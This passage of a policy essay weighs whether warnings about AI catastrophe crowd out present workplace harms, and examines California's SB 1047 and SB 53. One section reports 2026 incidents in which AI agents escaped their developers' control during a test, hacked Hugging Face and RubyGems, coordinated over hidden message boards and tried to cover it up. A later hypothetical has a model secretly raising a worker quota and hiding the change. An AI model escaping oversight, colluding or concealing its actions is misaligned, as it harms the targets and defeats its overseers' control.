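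Much of this software is not the kind of AI the summit was meant to address, which is a more awkward problem for the letter. But Sunak's government had announced that AI would "fundamentally alter the way we live, work, and relate to one another". The signatories quoted that line to him, and it was reasonable to expect a summit with that premise to cover work.

### What "speculative" means after 2026

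Critics use "speculative" to mean at least two things: that an AI catastrophe has not happened, which is true, or, more strongly, that there is no good reason to think one could. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues for something close to the stronger claim, on the grounds that a rogue AI would run into physical limits and researchers would have several chances to stop it. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, took a narrower position in November 2026, separating real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and pointing to established methods of risk assessment.

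Events in 2026 weakened the stronger claim. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), outside investigators then found that about 1,200 agents had used secret message boards they had built to coordinate the attack, and had tried to cover it up. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own agents had hacked other companies. OpenAI's agents also got into the portal of Australia's public health insurance programme, according to Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026).

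In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also hit RubyGems, a code repository used by developers across the software industry. The researchers who discovered this said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, Futrelle reports. OpenAI insists the agents' actions were "benign".

The agents in these incidents hacked computers, which does not show that AI will kill large numbers of people. Futrelle notes that the agents did not display superhuman intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. That is an informed impression, but nobody has a way to measure how close the attack came to one.

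The incidents do show that agents can ignore instructions, work together and hide what they did, outside a laboratory and against real targets. In 2023 the signatories could reasonably call the loss of control over AI remote, but by the end of 2026 it had happened several times on a small scale. "Speculative" still fairly describes human extinction, but it no longer describes all the risks that catastrophic-risk laws cover, because these laws set their thresholds far below extinction. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more, for example from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

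Another incident is hard to classify as either a present harm or a catastrophic risk. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) retells a CNN report about a US military analyst who used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship. The chatbot made up a cargo of nuclear weapons components. American forces were on their way to board the ship when officials realised the mistake. Marcetic treats this as a present harm of flawed AI and says that the debate over superintelligence is largely irrelevant, though he does not dismiss the worry about rogue agents.

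But an armed confrontation between two nuclear powers is also the kind of disaster that people who worry about catastrophe have in mind. The cause was the ordinary mistake of trusting an unreliable tool. A manager who signs whatever dismissal letter the software produces makes a similar mistake, with much smaller consequences.

### Rare disasters and weekly injuries

Even if catastrophe is unlikely, its size may justify a law. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed seven people after managers overruled engineers who had warned about frozen seals. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real figure was closer to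 1 in 100. Price suggests that the limit for a risk to the whole human species should be stricter than commercial aviation's record, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

Even an unlikely harm can have a large expected toll if it would kill enough people. If AI had, as an illustration, a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll would be 80,000 deaths a year. A law that reduced this risk by 1% would save 800 lives a year on average.

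The obvious objection is that anybody can justify anything by naming a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who promises a vast reward in return for a wallet. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general but replies that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Other experts think such figures are baseless. Price responds that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to set the risk aside, because wrongly dismissing it would do much more harm than wrongly taking it seriously.

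This is a good reply to anyone who says lawmakers should ignore catastrophe because it is speculative. Price was criticising a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The letter did not go that far, so his criticism applies to it only in part.

The choice of which law to pass first depends on how much each law would achieve, as well as on the size of the harm it addresses. Nobody can measure how far a duty to publish a safety plan reduces the chance of catastrophe. The benefit of a workplace rule is easier to check. Amazon's job-rotation trial was small, but it produced an injury figure that an inspector or a legislator could test elsewhere. A legislator can therefore accept Price's principle and still pass warehouse rules first, as long as frontier models are addressed too.

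### Whether AI companies gain

The AI companies' own conduct is evidence against the fourth premise. If rules on future models sheltered these companies, they should have welcomed SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols for the most expensive models. Instead, the industry's opposition was "fierce and nearly uniform", according to Obsolete. Anthropic came closest to supporting the bill, but only on condition of extensive changes, most of which it appears to have got.

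Some opponents of the bill used the distraction argument. Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, quotes members of Congress who objected that the bill dealt with "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored discrimination and workforce displacement. Obsolete adds that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, claimed to share the suspicion that the industry was promoting fear of extinction for its own benefit. A company that opposes binding rules on its models can benefit from the argument that such rules are a distraction.

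Timnit Gebru gave a better version of the premise when she told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that AI executives market their systems as all-powerful so that nobody discusses how faulty they are. In her view, they lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. Two days earlier, on 29 September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House.

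Gebru's account fits both this and the fight over SB 1047. Obsolete attributes the industry's opposition partly to the bill's reliance on liability, and concedes that a licensing system might have favoured established companies. So AI companies may well gain from talk of catastrophe that ends in voluntary promises, but they have fought a law under which they could be sued. This is a reason to make catastrophic-risk laws stricter, but it gives much less support to the idea that such laws benefit the industry.

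The suspicion that the warnings are marketing is also hard to reconcile with who is giving them. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, describes the left's objection as "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. Phillips answers that many of the people who want stronger precautions are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has no AI model to sell and has warned about risks to the banking system. A researcher who resigns from Anthropic in protest has no obvious reason to promote AI either.

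Lennard finds the timing of the executives' warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing. But the warnings also came within weeks of the report on the Hugging Face attack, which explains the timing at least as well.

Employers and vendors of workplace software would gain if legislators passed a frontier-model law instead of one on monitoring or quotas. They would gain nothing if legislators passed both, so for them the fourth premise depends entirely on the third.

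### A wildfire bill and a flood

Lessig replied to the members of Congress that nobody should reject a bill on wildfires because it does nothing about floods. He agreed that California and Congress should address the other risks and pointed out that California alone had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many aimed at those risks.

This is a convincing defence of a single bill. A statute can address one problem, and rules on toilet breaks for warehouse pickers would be out of place in a law on training frontier models. The analogy is a weaker defence of a legislature's whole record. If a town floods every spring and its council passes only wildfire ordinances, residents whose homes flood can fairly complain, even if every ordinance is sensible. Introducing 50 bills also doesn't mean passing them.

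The signatories' complaint was stronger against the summit than it would have been against a statute. A legislature can pass two bills in one session, but a two-day meeting has one agenda and a limited number of seats.

Others reject the choice. An essay in Time compares AI to climate change, where governments have to deal with air pollution and current disasters while preparing for worse weather later. It argues that present harms and extinction risk share root causes, but concedes that the work on each sometimes differs. Sneha Revanur, whose youth organisation Encode Justice helped to write SB 1047, told Obsolete that the split between short-term and long-term risks was a "false choice", since both camps face the same companies. Price also supports governing both together because decisions about a technology now can limit the options later.

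AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, takes a similar position in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It accepts that long-term risks are serious but refuses to focus only on human-level AI when existing models already need urgent regulation.

At least one politician has taken up both causes. Senator Bernie Sanders chaired the committee that investigated injuries at Amazon, and in September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligent AI, as Phillips reports. One senator's record cannot show that the causes never compete for time, money or public concern. Testing that third premise requires experiments and a review of what legislatures have passed.

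### Who gets a seat

The letter's last complaint was partly right. Its signatories called civil society's involvement "selective and limited", which is more accurate than saying it was absent. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* says that some civil society organisations joined the roundtables at Bletchley with ministers and the heads of the largest AI companies, although it calls the event "undoubtedly an exclusive affair". Bell objected that unions and civil society had no "proper representation", and a few places at a roundtable would not have met the demand for an equal say.

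The premise is weaker in American state politics. Khan and Bernhardt's policy guide covers more than 350 bills and laws on technology that unions introduced or that directly affect workers. In 2025, unions in California, Massachusetts and several other states put forward broad bills on monitoring and algorithmic management. Workers' representatives were there when legislators wrote the rules, but none of those bills became law that year because they lacked the votes or the governor's signature. Khan and Bernhardt do find that bills setting terms for bringing AI into particular industries often lack input from workers.

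Later summits included workers somewhat more. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) describes how the original focus on safety became diluted over the series. Trade unions took part in the Paris summit of February 2025, where Eric Manzi of the International Trade Union Confederation spoke about protecting and involving workers, according to Scoop's *AI Action Summit*.

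At the New Delhi summit a year later, one session covered the labour market. The Government of India's *Labour Market Resilience in Focus as India AI Impact Summit 2026* describes a discussion of changing jobs and of pressure on employment for young people in occupations exposed to AI. The session would have been more useful to someone who fears losing a job to AI than to a warehouse picker working to a quota.

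*India AI Summit*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that the summit's agenda never examined how AI redistributes risks and benefits, although workers and communities already feel the effects. *Global/India* (2026), from Amnesty International, an original signatory of the letter, criticises the summit for failing to rein in harmful uses of AI by governments and companies.

Moving away from frontier risk therefore did not give workers the equal seat that the letter had asked for. It did not bring firmer commitments either. According to Deccan Herald, Bletchley, despite its exclusivity, came closest to concrete government commitments with real requirements for technology companies.

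## Tests of whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

The distraction argument is partly a psychological claim that people who hear about extinction will worry less about what AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

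In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about present risks, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in content but not in style.

Participants then rated statements about catastrophic risks, present risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question could mix up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter, so in the second experiment they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact. The third experiment used all three questions.

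The table gives the change in ratings among people who read the catastrophe headlines. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values upward because they tested many hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
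|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
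| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven results on present harms also went up, but only one of those increases is statistically solid. In the third experiment, people in every group still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

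The one fall came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment did not reproduce this fall. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a real fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. But the third experiment had no British participants, so it repeated the test on only half of the population that had produced the fall.

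Hoes and Gilardi list bias, misinformation, job losses and ethical problems as present harms, but not workplace surveillance or injury. The finding may well apply to those too, but bias and job losses were already familiar worries, and people may be more likely to keep worrying about a familiar harm than about one they have hardly heard of.

Another limitation is that participants didn't have to choose between risks when rating them, so they could give both catastrophe and bias nine out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and asked about support for a petition and for AI policies, which come closer to political priorities, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor proxy for years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the finding more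 carefully than the article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Catastrophe may also hold public attention less well than everyday worries do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers, who work at advocacy and campaign organisations, take the risk of extinction seriously. They propose using everyday worries to build public demand for rules that would also reduce that risk. This would reverse the distraction argument, since campaigners against catastrophe would rely on present harms to get a hearing.

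The test predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, and people may find catastrophe easier to picture now. Its message about jobs was also about losing work to AI, which is a different fear from being timed and disciplined by software.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from articles, blog posts and interviews. Their version has two premises:

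1. Discussion of existential risk from AI (a) increases hype and investment, (b) leads technology executives to dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, (c) leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks, and (d) leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the first premise of the argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of catastrophe caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

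The researchers accept that investment in generative AI soared to $25.2 billion in 2023, but think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. They also accept that AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but executives in other industries have long been prominent too, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down risks. The researchers found little evidence that AI companies steer debate towards the future. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted everyone to talk about catastrophe.

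As evidence about politicians, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise, because attention to one risk can spread to others. They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady and that organisations working on it were still getting funding. They call this evidence "suggestive", and it is weak, because an organisation can keep its funding while its share of the total shrinks. They concede that "some" distraction is possible, since a measure such as removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

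Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 pause letter. He therefore has a stake in the answer, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

The reconstruction makes the argument easier to defeat than it should be. Its first premise fails if any one of the four effects is missing, but the argument needs only one of them to be real. Workers could lose out if politicians alone had shifted their attention and executives and investors had behaved as before.

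The evidence on politicians is also dated. In 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier-model law, and vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated management at work. The 2024 laws on deepfakes address a present harm but don't help warehouse pickers, so a legislature can act on present harms and still neglect those at work.

### Where legislators' attention goes

A catastrophic-risk bill can crowd out other bills by using up a committee's limited hearing time. If a committee has time for 20 bills in a session and a complicated frontier-model bill takes up five of those slots, four other bills go unheard, even if every member cares about warehouse injuries as much as before. An opinion survey would not detect this loss. Trippenbach and colleagues add that when the public gives an issue low priority, as it does with AI, elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome. Distraction could therefore happen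 among a few hundred legislators and officials without changing public opinion.

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that talk of catastrophe has crowded out present harms among governments. They describe a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers document and the speculative risks that dominate prominent international initiatives, such as the British summit and the G7's Hiroshima process. They reviewed 167 academic papers on the risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. About 40% raised concerns about bias and stereotypes, and only about 1% dealt with extreme or catastrophic risks.

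Domínguez Hernández and colleagues measured only one side of the gap, because they counted what academics write about but not what governments write about. It is also unsurprising that there are few papers about a disaster that has not happened. If anything, the count suggests that talk of catastrophe had not crowded present harms out of research.

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) analysed 684 proposed and enacted US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. An AI model had classified each document by which of 24 risks it covered, and whether it set out specific measures or only mentioned the risk briefly.

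| Risk | Documents that cover it | Share of all 684 | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

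Federal documents cover security and privacy more than labour, which is different from putting future harms ahead of present ones. Critics can fairly say that dangerous capabilities come up more than three times as often as inequality and job quality, but privacy, a present harm, comes up more often than either. AI pursuing its own goals, the classic extinction scenario, comes up almost as rarely as job quality.

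Hung and colleagues suggest that social and economic risks get little coverage because they raise questions of values and distribution on which the parties involved struggle to agree. That explanation would hold even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The count also has a large gap because the archive mostly excludes general laws, so a federal rule on repetitive lifting, for example, would not appear in it. None of the 24 categories is specifically about workplace surveillance or injury.

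State legislators introduce more bills about employment than about frontier models. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 state bills from 2025 that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It classified 9.6% of them as employment bills, 5.4% as AI safety bills and 2.9% as frontier model bills. In a broader set of 1,033 AI bills, 4.8% were about effects on labour and employment.

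Gluck and colleagues listed bills with direct implications for industry. Only one employment bill on the list, SB 7, passed both chambers, and it was vetoed. Two frontier-model bills, one in California and one in New York, became law. Three bills are too few to establish a pattern, even though these results look bad for workers. Most of the other bills on the list concerned subjects such as health care and chatbots, which could have displaced workplace bills just as easily as the frontier-model bills could. Gluck and colleagues also report that industry and free-market advocates opposed broad AI frameworks.

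The Berkeley Labor Center's guide to more than 350 technology bills and laws affecting workers does not settle whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. In it, Khan and Bernhardt give no figure for the share that passed. The nearest available rate comes from Gluck and colleagues' set, in which roughly 9% of bills on all subjects became law. The 2025 laws that Khan and Bernhardt describe mostly protect particular occupations from replacement or imitation. Illinois, for example, prohibited replacing mental health workers and community college faculty with AI, and Oregon barred companies from advertising chatbots as licensed nurses. So legislators did address workers' concerns, but they focused on whether software would take people's jobs rather than on how it affects people at work.

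*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state AI committees, found a similar tilt. Government services and the workforce and economy were among the committees' most prominent subjects, and the risks they raised included data privacy and potential job displacement. They discussed risks in far less depth than benefits, so these risks competed for attention mainly with AI's potential benefits rather than with other dangers.

 

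*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 state AI laws enacted that year by July. Companion chatbots were the most active subject, with 14 laws, and only Illinois was close to enacting a frontier-model law. Brennen suggests that federal pressure helped steer legislators towards subjects such as child safety, which President Trump's December 2025 order had excluded from federal pre-emption. Workplace monitoring is not among the trends he lists, although California passed its new No Robo Bosses Act after his count closed. Frontier-model laws are too rare to have taken up much legislative time in most states. They could more plausibly have displaced workplace bills in the few legislatures, such as California's and New York's, that have worked on both subjects.

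### A study that could settle the question

None of these counts covers the same legislature before and after it takes up catastrophic risk. A researcher could make that comparison using committee calendars. They would first collect every state bill over several years on electronic monitoring, speed quotas, automated discipline and workplace injury, including bills that never mention AI. For each bill, they would record whether it got a hearing, how long the hearing lasted, and whether the bill reached a vote and became law. Hung and colleagues' distinction between a brief mention and a specific measure would help separate serious bills from gestures.

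Comparing committees within a legislature would be better than comparing states. A comparison of states would mislead because an active legislature may introduce many workplace bills and many frontier-model bills, so the two could rise together even if they competed for time. Suppose the share of workplace bills that get a hearing falls from 60% to 40% in the committee that takes up a frontier-model bill, and from 60% to 55% in the other committees. The extra fall of 15 percentage points would be an estimate of displacement.

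However, legislators choose when to introduce frontier-model bills, and may do so when they have already lost interest in labour. An event outside their control would help with this problem. OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack came in late July 2026, after most state legislatures had finished for the year, so researchers could compare the 2027 sessions with earlier ones.

The researcher would also need lobbying records. If workplace bills fail wherever employers and technology companies lobby hardest, whether or not a frontier-model bill is on the calendar, then their opposition is the better explanation. If workplace bills lose hearings when a frontier-model bill arrives and lobbying has not changed, the distraction argument gains support. There are so few frontier-model bills to study that the results might still be inconclusive, and the researcher would then have to ask committee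 chairs and their staff why particular workplace bills never got a hearing.

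## California's frontier model bills: SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature has passed bills on both frontier models and workplace software, so its statutes show fairly clearly what a catastrophic-risk law leaves out. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both frontier-model bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year later.

### What SB 1047 would have required

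The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered some models made by retraining one of these.

SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and acts by a model with limited human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A model's acts counted only if a person who did the same would be committing a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The definition also included other grave harms of comparable severity.

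SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing the model, they would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with no seat reserved for labour, would have approved changes to the thresholds.

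None of these duties concerned how an employer treats its workers. The bill protected whistleblowers, but only those working for AI developers and their contractors.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

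The complaint about high-risk uses is close to the labour critics' argument. Software that dismisses workers makes critical decisions, often using sensitive data about them. By that standard, a warehouse tracking program deserves more attention than a frontier model used for low-stakes tasks.

But labour critics wanted rules on employers, and Newsom's message proposed none. His point about smaller models was also about catastrophe, because he worried they could be as dangerous as the models the bill covered. He had also objected at a technology conference earlier that month that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", CBS News reported.

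Newsom's later decisions suggest that his argument about regulating uses was at least partly a pretext. He signed SB 53, which still identifies models by computing power, regardless of whether they make critical decisions. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, a bill on the kind of high-risk use described in his SB 1047 veto message. If regulating uses had been his main concern, he would more likely have signed SB 7 and vetoed SB 53.

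On a fairer reading, Newsom may have sincerely wanted a different frontier law when he vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, he accepted that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe and asked for rules based on evidence. He also pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. SB 53 is much lighter than SB 1047 and follows the advice of an expert group he convened after the veto. But the message is poor evidence that he wanted stronger rules on algorithmic management.

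### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later retraining. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, puts most of its duties on the large developers.

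| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
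| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk and how it uses outside assessors. The law sets no standard that these explanations must meet. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

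SB 1047 allowed much larger penalties than SB 53 does. For a model that cost $200 million in computing, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation that hurt someone or posed an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

Many of the differences came late. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed amendments meant to address opponents' concerns, which removed outside audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million.

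All these duties depend on the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

- gives "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
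- acts with "no meaningful human oversight" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

### A year of warehouse injuries under the definition

A hypothetical employer has 100,000 warehouse workers and uses a scan counter like the one in the hypothetical warehouse described earlier. At 6.5 recordable injuries per 100 workers a year, close to Amazon's rate in 2023, it has 6,500 injuries a year. SB 53 does not define "serious injury", but if one in ten of these counts, 650 people are seriously injured, which is 13 times the statute's figure of 50.

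| Test | What SB 53 requires | Result for the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Fails |
| Regulated company | A frontier developer | Fails |
| Cause | Help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime, or escape from control | Fails |
| Single incident | All the harm comes from one incident | Fails |
| Size | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Passes for the whole year, fails for any one incident |

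The employer's revenue is well over $500 million, but that threshold applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. A warehouse company that also trained such a model would count as a frontier developer, though its duties under the law would cover the model and not the scan counter.

Lower thresholds would not change the overall result. If one serious injury were enough, a strained back could meet the size and single-incident tests, at least when the worker can identify the lift that caused it. But many musculoskeletal disorders build up over months and cannot be traced to one lift. Cutting the computing threshold to zero would not help either, because the scan counter is not a model trained on broad data for general use.

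The July 2025 draft came closer. It counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the July edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A quota that an employer enforces all year could arguably be a course of conduct, and this employer's 650 would exceed the draft's threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. But the harm also had to involve a "dangerous capability", such as helping with a weapon or a cyberattack, and timing a picker is not one.

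The list of causes is therefore the main obstacle. Even if legislators changed every number in the definition, it would still not cover the warehouse, because the software there does an ordinary job that the employer wants done.

### A frontier model as the manager

If a warehouse replaces its scan counter with a frontier model that sets each picker's target, the company that trained the model is a frontier developer under SB 53, but the law imposes no duties on the employer.

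The injuries also still lack a cause that the definition covers. A foreman who sets a pace that ruins workers' backs is not normally committing assault, so a model that sets the same pace would not meet the part of the definition on assault. The model has not evaded anyone's control either, because it is enforcing the pace its user asked for.

The result could change if the model disobeyed. Suppose the employer tells it to cap the target at 216 picks an hour, but the model raises it to 300 and hides the change. The model has evaded the control of its user. If the higher target led to serious injuries to more than 50 people in one incident, the harm could meet the whole definition.

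The reporting duty might apply at a much lower level of harm. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. If the disobedient model injured a single picker, its developer would arguably have to tell the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the employer had ordered 300 picks an hour itself, SB 53 would not require anyone to report the same injury.

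Taking workers' pay might also meet the definition, because theft is one of the listed crimes and property includes intangible property. If a model with no meaningful oversight took just over $1,000 from each of a million workers in one dishonest payroll run, the total would exceed $1 billion, and a court might treat it as a single incident of theft. This case is far-fetched, but it comes closer to meeting the definition than thousands of real back injuries do.

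SB 1047's definition of critical harm was somewhat broader than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It had no single-incident condition, required only that the model act with "limited" human oversight, and included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence. A frontier model that recklessly kept people working through a heatwave until many of them died might have met it, but ordinary strains and sprains would not have.

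One part of SB 53 does touch everyday uses: it requires frontier developers to publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on how customers may use it. A developer whose general terms prohibited covert monitoring of workers would have to disclose that rule. But the statute doesn't require developers to have such a rule or employers to follow it.

### Whose work SB 53 protects

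SB 53 adds a chapter to California's Labor Code that covers frontier developers' employees who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act.

The whistleblower protection is strong for the employees it covers. If an employee shows that speaking up probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

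Few people qualify, however. The September amendments removed contractors, including outside testers and auditors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late changes narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer on another team can still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, but that law gives less protection to someone who has noticed a serious danger that breaks no rule.

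Business groups opposed SB 53's whistleblower chapter partly because California already had whistleblower protections, including a law covering people who report unsafe working conditions. A warehouse picker who complains about the pace therefore has some protection against retaliation without SB 53. The picker's harder problem is getting the quota lowered, and SB 53 gives no official the power to do that.

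### Where the unions stood

The September analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists three labour organisations as supporters: the California Federation of Labor Unions, the state body of the AFL-CIO; SEIU California, the state's service employees' union; and a district council of the Iron Workers. It lists no unions among the opponents, who were mainly business and technology associations. The Teamsters, who organise many warehouse workers and drivers, are on neither list. They may simply not have sent a letter, and the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

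The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign SB 1047 in 2024. Actors have their own reasons to worry about AI, which can copy their voices and faces, so the union's support is weak evidence of the bill's value to warehouse workers.

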